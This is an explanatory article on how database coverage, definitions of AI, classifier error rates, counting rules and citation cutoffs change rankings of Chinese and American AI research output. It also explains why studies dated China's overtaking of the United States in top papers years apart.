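# How measurement choices shape claims about which nation leads in AI

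## What is being counted when a country is said to lead in AI

Governments, journalists and researchers regularly compare countries by their strength in artificial intelligence (AI), and the comparison between the United States and China draws the most attention. The evidence is usually a count of scientific papers about AI, citations to those papers, patents, researchers, or AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. No standard definition of AI exists, so whoever makes the count must decide which papers or patents qualify. They must also choose which database to search and how to credit work that people in several countries did together. These decisions affect the size of the lead and sometimes which country holds it.

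Beckert and Kroll (2024), of the German innovation research institute Fraunhofer ISI, observed in *Definition of the research and innovation field of "Artificial Intelligence"* that China had ranked first for years in both AI papers and citations. Yet they noted that since the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, most people had the impression that the main innovations came from the United States. Some commentators attributed this mismatch to size, since China has more AI researchers than any other country. Others held that Chinese papers lacked substance. Beckert and Kroll attributed it to the field itself, a mixture of quite different technologies that each ranking defines in its own way, often without a stated definition.

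Different measures still put different countries first. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely used annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), ranks China first in papers, citations and patents granted, and the United States first in "notable" AI models, with 50 in 2025 to China's 30.

### The choices behind a ranking

Different measures of AI leadership count the work of different institutions. Companies made 91.6 percent of the notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's data, but they wrote only 11.5 percent of the AI papers of 2024, most of which came from universities. This helps explain how China can lead in papers and the United States in notable models.

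Epoch AI, a research group, selects the models on the list by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation rates, and it keeps adding to the list. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web version of the same chapter, lists 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones for the same year. This update barely changed the ratio between the two countries.

The choice of database also affects the count. Scopus and Web of Science, the two commercial indexes that researchers have long relied on, favour English-language journals, while a large part of Chinese science appears in Chinese. OpenAlex, a free index launched in 2022, was meant to offer wider coverage, and Stanford HAI now uses it. In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) checked OpenAlex against a list of 1,987 core Chinese-language journals in all subjects. It included 37 percent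 of the journals and, for those it included, only 24 percent of the articles.

Coverage that changes from year to year can distort comparisons more than coverage that is consistently low. In OpenAlex, China's output of papers labelled as English, again across all subjects, rose to match that of the United States in 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016. Scopus and Web of Science show only steady growth for both countries. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) traced the bump to the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the largest bibliographic database in China. CNKI supplied about 60 to 70 percent of China's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011 and almost none by 2016. When the researchers removed those papers, the bump disappeared. They also checked a sample of the CNKI papers that OpenAlex had labelled as English and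 found that 99 percent were in Chinese. An analyst relying on the raw series would have wrongly concluded that China reached parity in 2011 and that its output then collapsed.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, deliberately included Chinese-language papers by merging CNKI with five mostly English-language sources. Its *Counting AI Research* warns that its totals may therefore differ from other counts.

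Someone must then decide which papers in the database are about AI. A keyword search looks for terms from a fixed list in the title, abstract or text. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new papers. A citation-based method uses what a paper cites and what cites it. The choice matters a good deal. CSET's *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* compared three definitions and found that all three agreed on only 19 percent of the articles.

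Most rankings assign a paper to the country where its author works. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), a chart of CSET's counts, states that it goes by the author's workplace at the time of publication, not their country of origin. A graduate of a Beijing university who works for a Californian company therefore adds to the American total. *Bigger Than You Thought*, a study of China's contribution to world science, uses researchers' names as well as their addresses so that it can credit China for researchers who work abroad. That is reasonable to measure, but a government can learn little from it about what the institutions on its own territory can do.

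Many records lack a usable address. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, the country is unknown for 39.3 percent of AI papers, more than twice China's share of 17.8 percent. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025), which also drew on OpenAlex, put China's share near 36 percent by 2025. The two counts cover different years and divide credit differently, but the unknown papers could account for much of the gap. Excluding them from Stanford HAI's total raises China's share to about 29 percent and the American share from 7.3 to 12 percent.

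Papers with authors in several countries raise the question of credit. Under full counting (also called whole counting), every country with an author on the paper receives one whole paper. Fractional counting divides the one paper among the countries in proportion to their authors. Take an invented paper with three authors in China and one in the United States:

| Method | China | United States | Sum |
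|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Suppose, as an invented example, that 35 papers have authors only in China, 40 have authors only in the United States, and 25 have authors in both, with three-quarters of the credit for each joint paper going to China under fractional counting. Full counting puts the United States ahead, 65 to 60, while fractional counting puts China ahead, 53.75 to 46.25. Both results are valid because, as the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a United States federal agency, explains in *Publications Output*, full counting assesses participation and fractional counting assesses proportionate contribution. The difference is large for a country whose researchers often work with foreigners. For 2018, in all fields of science and engineering, the United States had about 549,000 articles by full counting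 and 423,000 by fractional counting.

Many rankings then count only highly cited papers, usually those in the top 10, 5 or 1 percent by citations for their field and year. This cutoff is a rough proxy for quality, and it can put a different country first than the totals do. In Stanford HAI's data, China had the larger share of all AI citations in 2024, while the United States had more of the year's 100 most-cited papers, 46 to 41.

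The number of top papers a country produces also differs from the share of its papers that reach the top. NCSES gives the example of a world with 10,000 articles, 7,000 from one country and 3,000 from another, in which each country has 50 of the 100 most cited. The two countries are tied by number, but 0.7 percent of the first country's articles are among the most cited, compared with 1.7 percent of the second's. A claim about China's "quality" may refer to either measure, and a country with a very large output can easily rank high on number and low on share.

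Finally, the time window covers both the publication years counted and the time papers have had to collect citations. A ten-year total includes years in which China published less, so it tends to favour the United States. The software company Zeta Alpha ranked the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 only about fourteen months after the start of that year. Beckert and Kroll thought this very short, because good research takes a while to reach readers.

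### When errors change the order

Any method for picking out AI papers makes two kinds of mistake. It labels some papers as AI that are not, and it misses some that are. Precision is the share of the papers a method labels as AI that really are AI. Recall is the share of all real AI papers that the method finds. Researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

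F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both parts are high, and it is a sensible score for a search engine. For a count it can mislead. If a country has N real AI papers, the method finds N × recall of them. Those make up a fraction of everything it labels, and that fraction is the precision. The number it reports is therefore

reported count = N × recall ÷ precision

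When a classifier's precision and recall are equal, its false positives and false negatives cancel out and the total is correct, even if many individual classifications are wrong. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example of an imperfect classifier that produces exactly the right count. A classifier with precision and recall of 0.6 has an F1 of only 0.6 but gives the correct total, while one with precision of 0.8 and recall of 0.9 has an F1 of 0.85 but overcounts by 12.5 percent.

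For a comparison between countries even a wrong total may do no harm. If the method reports 12.5 percent too many papers for everyone, the ratio between any two countries stays as it was. The trouble begins when recall ÷ precision differs from one country to the next. In an invented example, two countries have 100 real AI papers each. Precision is 0.8 for both, but recall is 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second:

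- first country: 100 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 112.5
- second country: 100 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75

The countries are equal, and the count gives the first a lead of 50 percent.

There are good reasons to expect counts of AI papers to miss different shares of Chinese and American work. According to the documentation for its Country Activity Tracker, a public tool for comparing countries, CSET used a classifier that tags only English-language papers and added Chinese-language ones by matching key phrases. These two methods may miss different shares of papers. Gaps in a database have the same effect. If a database holds only a quarter of some group of Chinese papers, even a perfect classifier will miss the other three quarters.

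A method can also distort comparisons when its error rates are the same in every country. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) studies programs that count how often news articles and party manifestos appeal to values such as security or achievement, but the same arithmetic applies to research papers. Suppose AI makes up 14 percent of one country's papers and 6 percent of another's, and a classifier finds half of the AI papers in each country and wrongly labels 5 percent of the rest as AI. It will report 11.3 percent for the first country and 7.7 percent for the second, shrinking a true difference of 8 percentage points to 3.6. False positives make up a larger part of the papers labeled as AI in the second country, where AI papers are scarcer, so precision is lower there (0.39 against 0.62). *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) explains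 that, with fixed error rates, counting labels gives an unbiased result at only one true share, which is about 9 percent in this example. The count underestimates AI's share in countries above that level and overestimates it in countries below.

Real error rates are rarely so even. In Yeste and Rosso's material, expert readers found that one value, the appeal to novelty and excitement, was 4.8 percentage points more common in manifestos than in news. Their main classifier nearly doubled the difference, and a language model reversed it. The best remedy was to have people label some documents from each group and correct each group's figure separately. For the clearest differences, about 20 documents per group were enough to improve on plain counts. A single precision or F1 score for a whole database, which is what a ranking can most easily offer, therefore does not show whether the ranking's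 comparison of two countries is sound. A reader comparing China with the United States would want a separate score for each.

### Four meanings of leading

A count may be free of all these errors and still have low construct validity, meaning that it is a poor measure of what people take it to represent. This problem is familiar from indices that score countries on their "readiness" for AI. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) cites work showing that such scores correlate closely with national wealth and the quality of government, so they may add little to what income figures already show.

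"Leading in AI" has at least four meanings. A country may lead in research output, which papers and citations measure fairly directly. It may lead in invention, for which patents are the usual evidence. It may be able to build frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Or it may use AI more widely than others in its economy and armed forces. CSET, which publishes many of the paper counts that others quote, has warned against inferring the other kinds of leadership from research output. Its analysts treat research as one input to innovation, and look at patents, investment and companies' capabilities before they judge a country's overall standing.

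The fourth meaning gets the least attention. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes a country's capacity to invent from its capacity to spread inventions through the economy, which he calls diffusion. Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that assessments of national power rely far too heavily on invention. If he is right, a country could come first in papers, patents and models and still gain less from AI than a rival that adopts it faster. However, Ding (2023) told the United States Senate's intelligence committee that his argument concerned long-run economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. Military use therefore needs separate evidence, and paper counts are a poor source of it because armed forces and their suppliers publish comparatively little.

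## Four ways of finding AI papers in one database

Papers are the most direct evidence of a country's research output, but two analysts who search the same database can report different national shares because each has to decide which papers are about AI. In *Identifying AI Research* (2023), CSET analysts Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham measured how much that decision matters by running four methods of finding AI papers on the same 72.6 million publications. They assigned papers to countries in the same way each time, so any difference between the results comes from the method.

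The publications came from CSET's merged database, which includes the Chinese database CNKI. They cover all subjects, date from 2010 or later, and are each linked by citation to at least one other publication. The analysts used full counting.

### How each method works

The keyword search uses 104 English and 35 Chinese terms that CSET chose by hand in 2019 and 2020. The analysts first searched for papers containing obvious phrases such as "machine learning". They then looked for other terms common in those papers, checked how authors used them, and kept the ones that tended to occur in relevant work. They repeated this until they had a final list. A paper counts as AI if its title or abstract contains any term on the list.

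CSET built the English and Chinese lists separately, and they do not match. The English list includes "image processing" and "feature extraction", techniques that engineers use in many fields, while the Chinese list has no equivalent of either. The Chinese list includes the term for human-computer interaction, which is missing from the English one. The same research could therefore qualify in one language but not the other.

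The field-of-study method comes from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that Microsoft closed in 2021. It divides computer science into 34 subfields, including artificial intelligence and machine learning. A program converts each paper's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The program also converts a description of each subfield, drawn from Wikipedia articles and the academic sources they cite. A paper gets a higher score for a subfield the closer its numbers are to the subfield's. Schoeberl and colleagues counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields.

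This scoring works directly only on English text. For each paper without English text, the analysts averaged the scores of the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. Only one in five non-English publications received a score this way.

The classifier learns from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference accepts them. Authors choose subject tags for each paper, and volunteer editors review the tags. Dunham, Melot and Murdick, a CSET team, used these tags as free expert labels in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (2020). They counted six tags as AI: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. They trained a language model to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it had any of these tags. The model could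 then classify papers that had never appeared on arXiv.

The 2023 study used a newer model and many more examples, because the number of arXiv papers with AI tags had grown by 130 percent. Its classifier, like the earlier one, works only on English text.

A classifier of this kind is easier to keep current than a keyword list, because authors keep tagging new papers. When Dunham and colleagues tested CSET's keywords on arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019, the list did best on papers from 2019, the year they wrote it, and steadily worse on older ones. Because such a list misses more of the early papers, it exaggerates growth and tends to favour countries whose output is mostly recent, such as China.

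The last method uses CSET's Map of Science, which sorts papers into more than 120,000 clusters based on the citations between them. For each cluster, the analysts ran the older version of the classifier on the English-language papers and the keyword search on the Chinese-language ones. If a majority qualified, they counted the whole cluster as AI. This method can pick up papers in any language because it relies on citations rather than particular words. But it also counts unrelated papers in AI clusters and misses AI papers in other clusters. For example, a paper that uses deep learning to read X-rays might be in a radiology cluster and go uncounted.

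### How far the methods agree

The cluster method found 1.7 million AI papers, the keyword search 2.5 million, and the other two methods 2.7 million each. Together, the four methods found about 5 million different papers. Only about 595,000 of these, or 12 percent, appeared in all four sets of results, and nearly half appeared in just one.

The field scores and the classifier gave totals within 0.3 percent of each other, but only 56 percent of the papers in each selection also appeared in the other. The keyword search had the largest share of papers that no other method chose, at 28 percent. The cluster method had the smallest, at 10 percent, and 70 percent of its papers also appeared in the classifier's selection. That agreement is weak evidence that either method is right, because the older classifier had helped to label the clusters.

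No one has labelled all 72.6 million publications by hand, so the analysts could not calculate precision or recall for the full set. They ran two smaller tests instead. In one, they checked how many of 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences each method found. In the other, they compared each method's results with the subject tags on arXiv.

| Method | Recall, conference papers | Precision, arXiv | Recall, arXiv |
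|---|---|---|---|
| Field-of-study scores | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| Keyword search | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Citation clusters | 76% | 89% | 72% |
| arXiv classifier | 81% | 89% | 87% |

The classifier has an advantage on the conference test because many conference papers are also on arXiv, and its training data included some of them with their tags. The cluster method shares some of this advantage because it relies on the older classifier. For the arXiv test, the analysts set aside papers to check the classifier, but they defined correct answers using the same kind of tags it was trained on. Both tests therefore probably overstate how much better the classifier would do on unfamiliar material.

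Even without that comparison, the keyword result is worrying, because CSET's best list missed half the papers from the field's leading conferences. Some misses are reasonable, since the conferences also accept work on other subjects. For example, the classifier rejected a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, and few people would call that study AI research.

A test that does not depend on arXiv tags also favours trained models over lists. Lu et al. (2024), in *An ensemble approach for research article classification*, had people label 4,000 articles as AI or not. They combined a language model with rules based on keywords and subject categories, and reached a precision of 92 percent and a recall of 97 percent. Their F1 score was 0.15 higher than that of an existing keyword method. However, they gathered the articles with a broad keyword and category search, so their model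 cannot find AI papers that this search misses.

Good test scores may not carry over to a whole database. About 16 percent of the papers in the arXiv test were AI, and the classifier's scores imply that it wrongly accepted about 2 percent of the rest. CSET's merged set has roughly 62 million publications with English text, most of them on other subjects. The same error rate would produce about 1.2 million false positives, more than 40 percent of the papers the classifier labeled as AI. The real rate is probably much lower, since a paper on medieval history is easier to reject than one on statistics. But Schoeberl and colleagues had no labels to measure it with, and the 89 percent precision applies only to arXiv.

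### What happens to China's lead

All four methods put China well ahead of the United States. The American share barely changes, while China's varies by nine percentage points.

| Method | Papers with Chinese text | China's share | US share | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 26% | 44% | 13% | 3.4 |
| Field-of-study scores | 21% | 41% | 13% | 3.2 |
| arXiv classifier | 19% | 38% | 14% | 2.7 |
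| Citation clusters | 16% | 35% | 13% | 2.7 |

Within this database, the method of finding AI papers changes the size of the gap between the two countries but not which one has more papers. The methods differ more when the gap is measured in number of papers than when it is measured as a ratio. China leads by about 770,000 papers in the keyword search and by about 380,000 in the citation clusters.

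The method also affects whether AI looks like a Chinese speciality. Across all subjects, 39 percent of the publications in the set had an author in China and 13 percent had one in the United States, a ratio of 3, so China's lead in AI papers is about as large as its lead overall. With the keyword search, China's share of AI papers is five points above its share of all papers, which suggests that its researchers concentrate on AI. But it is four points below with the clusters, which suggests the opposite.

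Language is the most likely reason for the variation. China's share is lower under methods that find a smaller proportion of papers with a title or abstract in Chinese. Subtracting that proportion from China's share leaves 18 to 20 percent of the total under every method. Four rounded figures cannot prove the cause, but the way the methods work also supports this explanation. Only the keyword search selects each Chinese-language paper by looking for AI terms in it. The classifier can find a Chinese-language paper only if the paper also has an English title or abstract, as many do. For papers without English text, the field scores and the clusters depend on citation links, so they can easily miss papers with few links.

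The same subtraction shows how much of China's lead depends on Chinese-language work. If every paper with Chinese text came from China, removing them all would cut the ratio of China's AI papers to those of the United States by about half, but China would still have about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many.

All four methods searched the same database, so the inclusion of CNKI does not by itself explain why their results differ. CNKI does add Chinese papers to the pool that every method searches, and it supplies much of the Chinese text that the methods classify differently. CSET's *Counting AI Research* presents publication trends both with and without CNKI. Counts that include CNKI are a better guide to how much AI research China does in total, while counts that exclude it are closer to measuring what each country contributes to the international, mostly English-language literature.

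Schoeberl and colleagues recommended the classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese text, but they did not test the Chinese keywords on Chinese-language papers. They advised careful manual checking because the English keyword list had missed so many English-language papers. Until someone does that checking, it is unclear whether counts that use the recommended combination give China too many papers or too few.

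Missing addresses are a smaller problem here. The country was unknown for 18 to 22 percent of the AI papers, depending on the method. Some of these papers must come from China and other countries, but even if all of them were American, China would still lead under three methods and tie with the United States, at 35 percent each, under the cluster method.

The order does change if the count covers only the leading conferences. Of the 88,305 conference papers, 45 percent had an author in the United States and 25 percent had one in China. This collection goes back to 2010, so it includes years when China's output was smaller, and it is far smaller than the full set, which contains millions of papers. If the keyword search missed American and Chinese conference papers at the same rate, it would have left out about 20,000 American papers and 11,000 Chinese ones. Their absence would hardly affect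 a comparison of total volume, but it would be a serious loss in a comparison of leading work.

### How much keyword lists differ

CSET's keyword search is one of many, and other searches can give totals several times larger or smaller. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (Liu, Shapira and Yue, 2021) compares four published search strategies, all applied to Web of Science journal articles from 2010 to May 2020. A search for the phrase "artificial intelligence" alone found 13,310 articles. A somewhat longer list of terms found 57,993, and the paper's own strategy found 337,174. A strategy from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, found 532,314, which is 40 times the smallest total.

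Much of WIPO's total came from general statistical terms. Three of its terms, "logistic regression", "hidden Markov model" and "fuzzy logic", matched 195,477 articles, more than a third of the number its whole list found. Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a patient developing a disease. Most of these articles were about public health and medicine, and only about 2 percent were in the database's own AI category. Liu and colleagues compared totals, not national shares, but a list like this would probably favour countries that publish a lot of medical research.

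The abbreviation "AI" is also a poor search term because it has many other meanings, including avian influenza, active ingredient and artificial insemination. More than 10,500 publications in Web of Science used "AI" together with "artificial insemination".

To avoid such mistakes, Liu and colleagues used a more systematic procedure than most. They started with ten core terms, such as "neural net" and "machine learning", and collected 204 other candidates from the keywords of known AI papers. For each candidate they calculated a hit ratio:

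hit ratio = articles with both the candidate and a core term ÷ all articles with the candidate

They accepted a term if the ratio was at least 70 percent and rejected it if the ratio was 30 percent or less. For terms in between, they read 25 randomly chosen abstracts that the core terms had missed, and kept the term if more than half were about AI. Finally, they added every article in the Web of Science category for artificial intelligence.

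Even this careful procedure depended on some close calls. "Computer vision", a central branch of AI, just missed the 30 percent cutoff with a hit ratio of 28.7 percent, although many vision papers still qualified through the AI category. "Random forest" passed the reading test but "decision tree" failed, even though a random forest is a collection of decision trees. "Feature extraction" and "feature selection" each had 12 relevant abstracts out of 25, one short of the number needed. One more relevant abstract in each sample could have increased the total by up to about 20,000 articles, or 6 percent. CSET's English list contains all of these terms except "decision tree".

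Lists also go out of date. Liu and colleagues rejected "chatbot" in 2020 because only 8 of the 25 abstracts they read were about AI, a result that would be surprising after the release of ChatGPT. CSET's list omits "language model" and "transformer", the design behind most of today's language models, so a search using it finds papers on these subjects only if they also contain an older term.

Adding more terms does not necessarily solve the problem. The publisher Elsevier cut 800,000 candidate terms to 797, but the outside experts it consulted could not agree on a set. Dunham and colleagues built their own version of Elsevier's method, which used a trained program to weigh the 797 terms. Their version found 49 percent of the AI papers in their arXiv test, compared with 43 percent for CSET's much shorter list and 85 percent for their classifier.

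Liu and colleagues used their own strategy and found a much narrower Chinese lead than CSET did. From 1991 to May 2020, China (including Hong Kong and Macau) had 118,000 AI articles and the United States had 99,400, a ratio of 1.2. The long period accounts for much of the difference, since the United States was far ahead in the 1990s. In the first months of 2020, China had just under 45 percent of the world's AI articles and the United States had about 20 percent, a ratio of more than 2.

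### Current shares

The two most recent counts use OpenAlex but define AI differently. Stanford HAI starts with English-language papers that OpenAlex places in computer science. A program then compares each title and abstract with a catalogue of about 15,000 computer science topics, of which 2,369 belong to AI. It looks for direct mentions of a topic and related wording, then removes matches that do not fit the rest of the paper. Because the search begins with computer science, it can miss AI research that OpenAlex files under medicine or engineering.

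For 2024, this method found about 258,000 AI papers. The shares reported earlier, 17.8 percent for China and 7.3 percent for the United States, give a ratio of 2.4. India, at 7.6 percent, was slightly ahead of the United States, but the country is unknown for 39.3 percent of the papers, so that gap of a quarter of a percentage point means very little.

China's lead over the United States is more secure, though less so than in CSET's data. To close the gap, American papers would have to outnumber Chinese ones among the papers with no known country by more than a quarter of that group. That is unlikely, because Chinese papers are more than twice as common as American ones where the country is known. But American papers may make up a larger share of the group with no known country than of the rest. About a quarter of the AI papers in Stanford HAI's count came from arXiv and similar sites. In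 CSET's copy of arXiv, which covers all subjects, 35 percent of papers had no known country, 25 percent had an American author and 9 percent had a Chinese one.

Missing addresses also make the recent trend hard to interpret. The American share fell by 3 percentage points in one year, while the unknown share jumped. Stanford HAI thinks the jump probably reflects changes in how well the database records addresses, and part of the American decline may have the same cause.

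Hung used a series published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which counts a paper only if OpenAlex tags it as artificial intelligence or machine learning. Papers on computer vision or language processing are left out unless they also have one of those two tags. In this series mainland China had 35.9 percent of AI papers in 2025 and the United States had 12 percent, a ratio of 3. The 2025 figures are provisional because OpenAlex adds some papers late.

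Hung's series leaves out papers with no known address, which make up about half of the AI papers in OpenAlex. On that basis, China's share for 2024 was 33.1 percent in Hung's series and 29 percent in Stanford HAI's data. Some of the difference is probably because Hung used fractional counting, while Stanford HAI used full counting, which helps the United States more than China. In Liu and colleagues' data, 41 percent of American AI articles had a foreign co-author, compared with 31 percent of Chinese ones.

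Hung's series is less reliable for earlier years. It shows China catching up with the United States between 2005 and 2006 and reaching 28.7 percent of the world's AI papers in 2010. China's share then drops to 17 percent in 2015 before rising again. Hung identified 2012 as a turning point for China, the European Union and India, and noted that it coincided with the breakthrough in deep learning and greater Chinese investment in AI.

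The dip is more likely due to OpenAlex's uneven coverage of CNKI, whose papers had almost vanished from the index by 2016. Because shares add up to 100 percent, the loss of Chinese papers would also have raised other countries' shares. The uneven coverage may also explain the early date at which China caught up. In Web of Science, where China's output across all subjects grew without such a dip, Liu and colleagues found that China passed the United States in AI articles in 2011.

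## When did China overtake the United States in top AI papers?

China published more AI papers than the United States under every method Schoeberl and colleagues tried, but the United States was well ahead at the leading conferences. To find out when China's best work caught up, analysts look for the crossover year, when China's share of highly cited papers passes the American share. Two research groups did this fifteen months apart, and their dates differ by seven years.

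In March 2019, Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI projected in *China May Overtake US in AI Research* that China would pass the United States in the top 1 percent of AI papers in 2025. In June 2020, Murdick, Dunham and Melot reported in CSET's *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* that China had already done so in 2018.

### A forecast and a measurement

Cady and Etzioni used the more than two million papers that Microsoft Academic Graph had assigned to its "artificial intelligence" field. They ranked each year's papers by citations and calculated the American and Chinese shares of the most-cited papers. Their data ended in 2018, so they drew a straight line through each country's last five years and extended both lines until they met. In 2018, the United States had 29 percent of the papers in the top 10 percent and China had 26.5 percent, and the lines met in early 2020. For the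 top 1 percent, they met in 2025.

A date obtained this way rests on two numbers:

crossover year = last year of data + gap in that year ÷ yearly shrinkage of the gap

If a hypothetical gap of 14 percentage points in 2018 shrank by 2 points a year, the lines would meet in 2025. At 3 points a year they would meet in 2022, and at 1.5 points in 2027. The rate is hard to measure well because the top 1 percent contains few papers. About 143,000 AI papers appeared in 2018, so the top 1 percent contained about 1,430, and each percentage point of that group was about 14 papers.

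Press coverage conveyed little of this uncertainty. MIT Technology Review's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* gave only one timeframe in its headline, "just two years," but the article gave three dates, from 2019 for the top half of papers to 2025 for the top 1 percent.

Murdick and colleagues calculated shares of the top 1 percent for each year from 2010 to 2019, rather than extrapolating. The two studies therefore disagree about 2018, a year both had measured. The United States was still ahead that year in AI2's data, but China passed it in CSET's data.

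### Where the seven years come from

In an appendix, Murdick and colleagues suggested several possible reasons for the difference. They did not rerun the count with one choice changed at a time, so nobody knows how many years each reason accounts for, but the likely direction of some of the effects is clear.

AI2 and CSET mostly counted different papers. AI2 relied on Microsoft's label and CSET on its arXiv-trained classifier, and the two selections overlapped by only 29 percent. Microsoft's scheme has separate fields for computer vision and natural language processing, so AI2 did not count vision papers that lacked the "artificial intelligence" label. China caught up early in vision, so leaving out some vision papers would tend to make the crossover appear later. Leaving out language papers, where the United States was stronger, would have the opposite effect.

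A later study by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), used the same Microsoft label and also put the United States far ahead. It credited each paper to the country of its last author, typically the head of the laboratory, and counted citations from the paper's first two years. For 2000 to 2021 as a whole, the United States had 43.9 percent of the top 1 percent of papers and China had 10.9 percent. China's share is low partly because the period includes the early years, but the American share declined only slightly over the period, which is hard to reconcile with a crossover in 2018. This suggests that Microsoft's label explains a good part of AI2's later date. The comparison is rough, because the last-author rule differs from the rules of both earlier studies and because this study covered 5.4 million papers,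 while AI2 covered a little over two million.

Murdick and colleagues compared three definitions on their own merged data. CSET's keywords found 1.08 million articles, Elsevier's method found 1.42 million, and CSET's classifier, built on a language model called SciBERT, found 1.73 million. Agreement among the three was somewhat higher for prominent papers, at 32 percent among the top 1 percent by citations compared with 19 percent overall. However, Murdick and colleagues plotted crossover years only for the SciBERT selection, so their comparison is weak evidence that a change of definition would have moved the date.

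The groups also assigned papers to countries differently. Cady and Etzioni counted an institution as American if its website ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if the site ended in .cn or .hk or if the institution's name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of eleven other names, such as Beijing, Wuhan and Tsinghua. This rule classifies the Chinese company Alibaba as American, and as written it omits American government laboratories with .gov addresses. Murdick and colleagues instead used recorded locations of institutions, which changed the country assigned to 10 percent of the articles.

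Cady and Etzioni thought the .com problem was minor because fewer than 2 percent of Chinese papers and 5.2 percent of American ones had a .com affiliation. But those are shares of all papers, and companies may well write a larger share of the most-cited ones. They also noticed that Microsoft Research Asia, a large laboratory in Beijing, was missing from their list of top Chinese institutions, and they suspected a defect in the data. Their own rule would also have kept the laboratory off the list if the database listed it under a microsoft.com address.

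Ties were another source of disagreement. Many papers have exactly the same number of citations, especially recent papers, most of which have had little time to collect them. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 papers, the top 1 percent has 100 places. Ninety papers have more than 20 citations, 48 of them American and 42 Chinese. Another 30 papers, 10 American and 20 Chinese, have exactly 20 citations and are tied for the last ten places.

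| Treatment of the tied papers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Include all 30 | 58 | 62 |
| Take ten, all of them American | 58 | 42 |
| Take ten, all of them Chinese | 48 | 52 |

CSET included every tied paper. AI2 did not explicitly address ties, so the order in which the database listed papers may have determined which of some tied papers were included. Including all ties makes the top group larger than 1 percent, and Murdick and colleagues noted that looser cutoffs generally raise China's share. CSET's treatment of ties therefore probably made its crossover date earlier.

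AI2 took its papers and citations from Microsoft Academic Graph alone. CSET merged that database with two others, Web of Science and Dimensions, and kept the highest citation count it found for each article. Articles in the top 5 percent had, on average, four times as many citations in Microsoft's database as in Web of Science. When Murdick and colleagues changed only the database, the crossover years moved by one to three years. Switching from AI2's data to CSET's would probably move them less, since Microsoft's database already held 90 percent of CSET's AI articles and usually supplied the citation count. The choice of sources is therefore unlikely to explain most of a seven-year difference.

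The two studies also used database copies from different dates, which the appendix does not mention. Cady and Etzioni used a copy from 21 February 2019, when papers from 2018 were less than fourteen months old and some were only a few weeks old. CSET's copies date from December 2019 to February 2020, so the same papers had at least ten months more to gather citations. Cady and Etzioni warned that citations lag and might understate the rising impact of Chinese research.

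### Papers with authors in both countries

AI2 used full counting, while CSET's 2020 study left out every article with authors in more than one of China, the United States and the European Union. Murdick and colleagues thought this had little effect on the overall count, because only 4 percent of AI articles had authors in more than one country.

Collaborations between the United States and China make up a much larger share of top AI papers than of AI papers overall. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* found that they accounted for 24 percent of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019.

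Excluding papers with both American and Chinese authors removes the same number from each country's total, so it changes the ratio between the totals but not which is larger. In a later CSET count, these joint papers made up 28 percent of highly cited American AI papers in 2021 and about 17 percent of Chinese ones. For every 100 joint papers, there were therefore about 357 American papers and 588 Chinese ones, or 1.6 Chinese papers for each American one. Excluding the joint papers leaves 257 and 488, which raises the ratio to 1.9.

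Leaving out papers with European co-authors can change which country ranks first. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compared the collaboration and citation links between countries with those expected by chance. It found that Germany and the United Kingdom had integrated only with the United States, while many other European countries had moved closer to both the United States and China. If Americans wrote more top papers with Europeans than Chinese researchers did, CSET's rule removed more American papers than Chinese ones and made China appear to overtake the United States earlier.

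Joint papers may be so common at the top because collaboration attracts citations. To test this, AlShebli and colleagues matched joint papers with others from the same year that had the same team size and last author's institution. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors had more citations than their matches throughout the period, while American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had an advantage only in the last five years. Better researchers may find foreign partners more easily, but the pattern held in comparisons of papers by the same last author.

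CSET found that much of the growth in China's highly cited AI papers, relative to the United States, came from work without foreign co-authors, so China's rise does not depend on internationally co-authored papers.

### How the citation cut moves the date

AI2's study shows most clearly how the cutoff for "top" papers affects the date when China overtakes the United States, because only the cutoff differs between its dates. CSET's later studies fit this pattern less closely.

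| Study | Papers counted | China passes the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cady and Etzioni | All AI papers | 2006 |
| Cady and Etzioni | Top 50 percent | 2019 (projected) |
| Cady and Etzioni | Top 10 percent | 2020 (projected) |
| Cady and Etzioni | Top 1 percent | 2025 (projected) |
| CSET, later update | Top 10 percent | 2016 |
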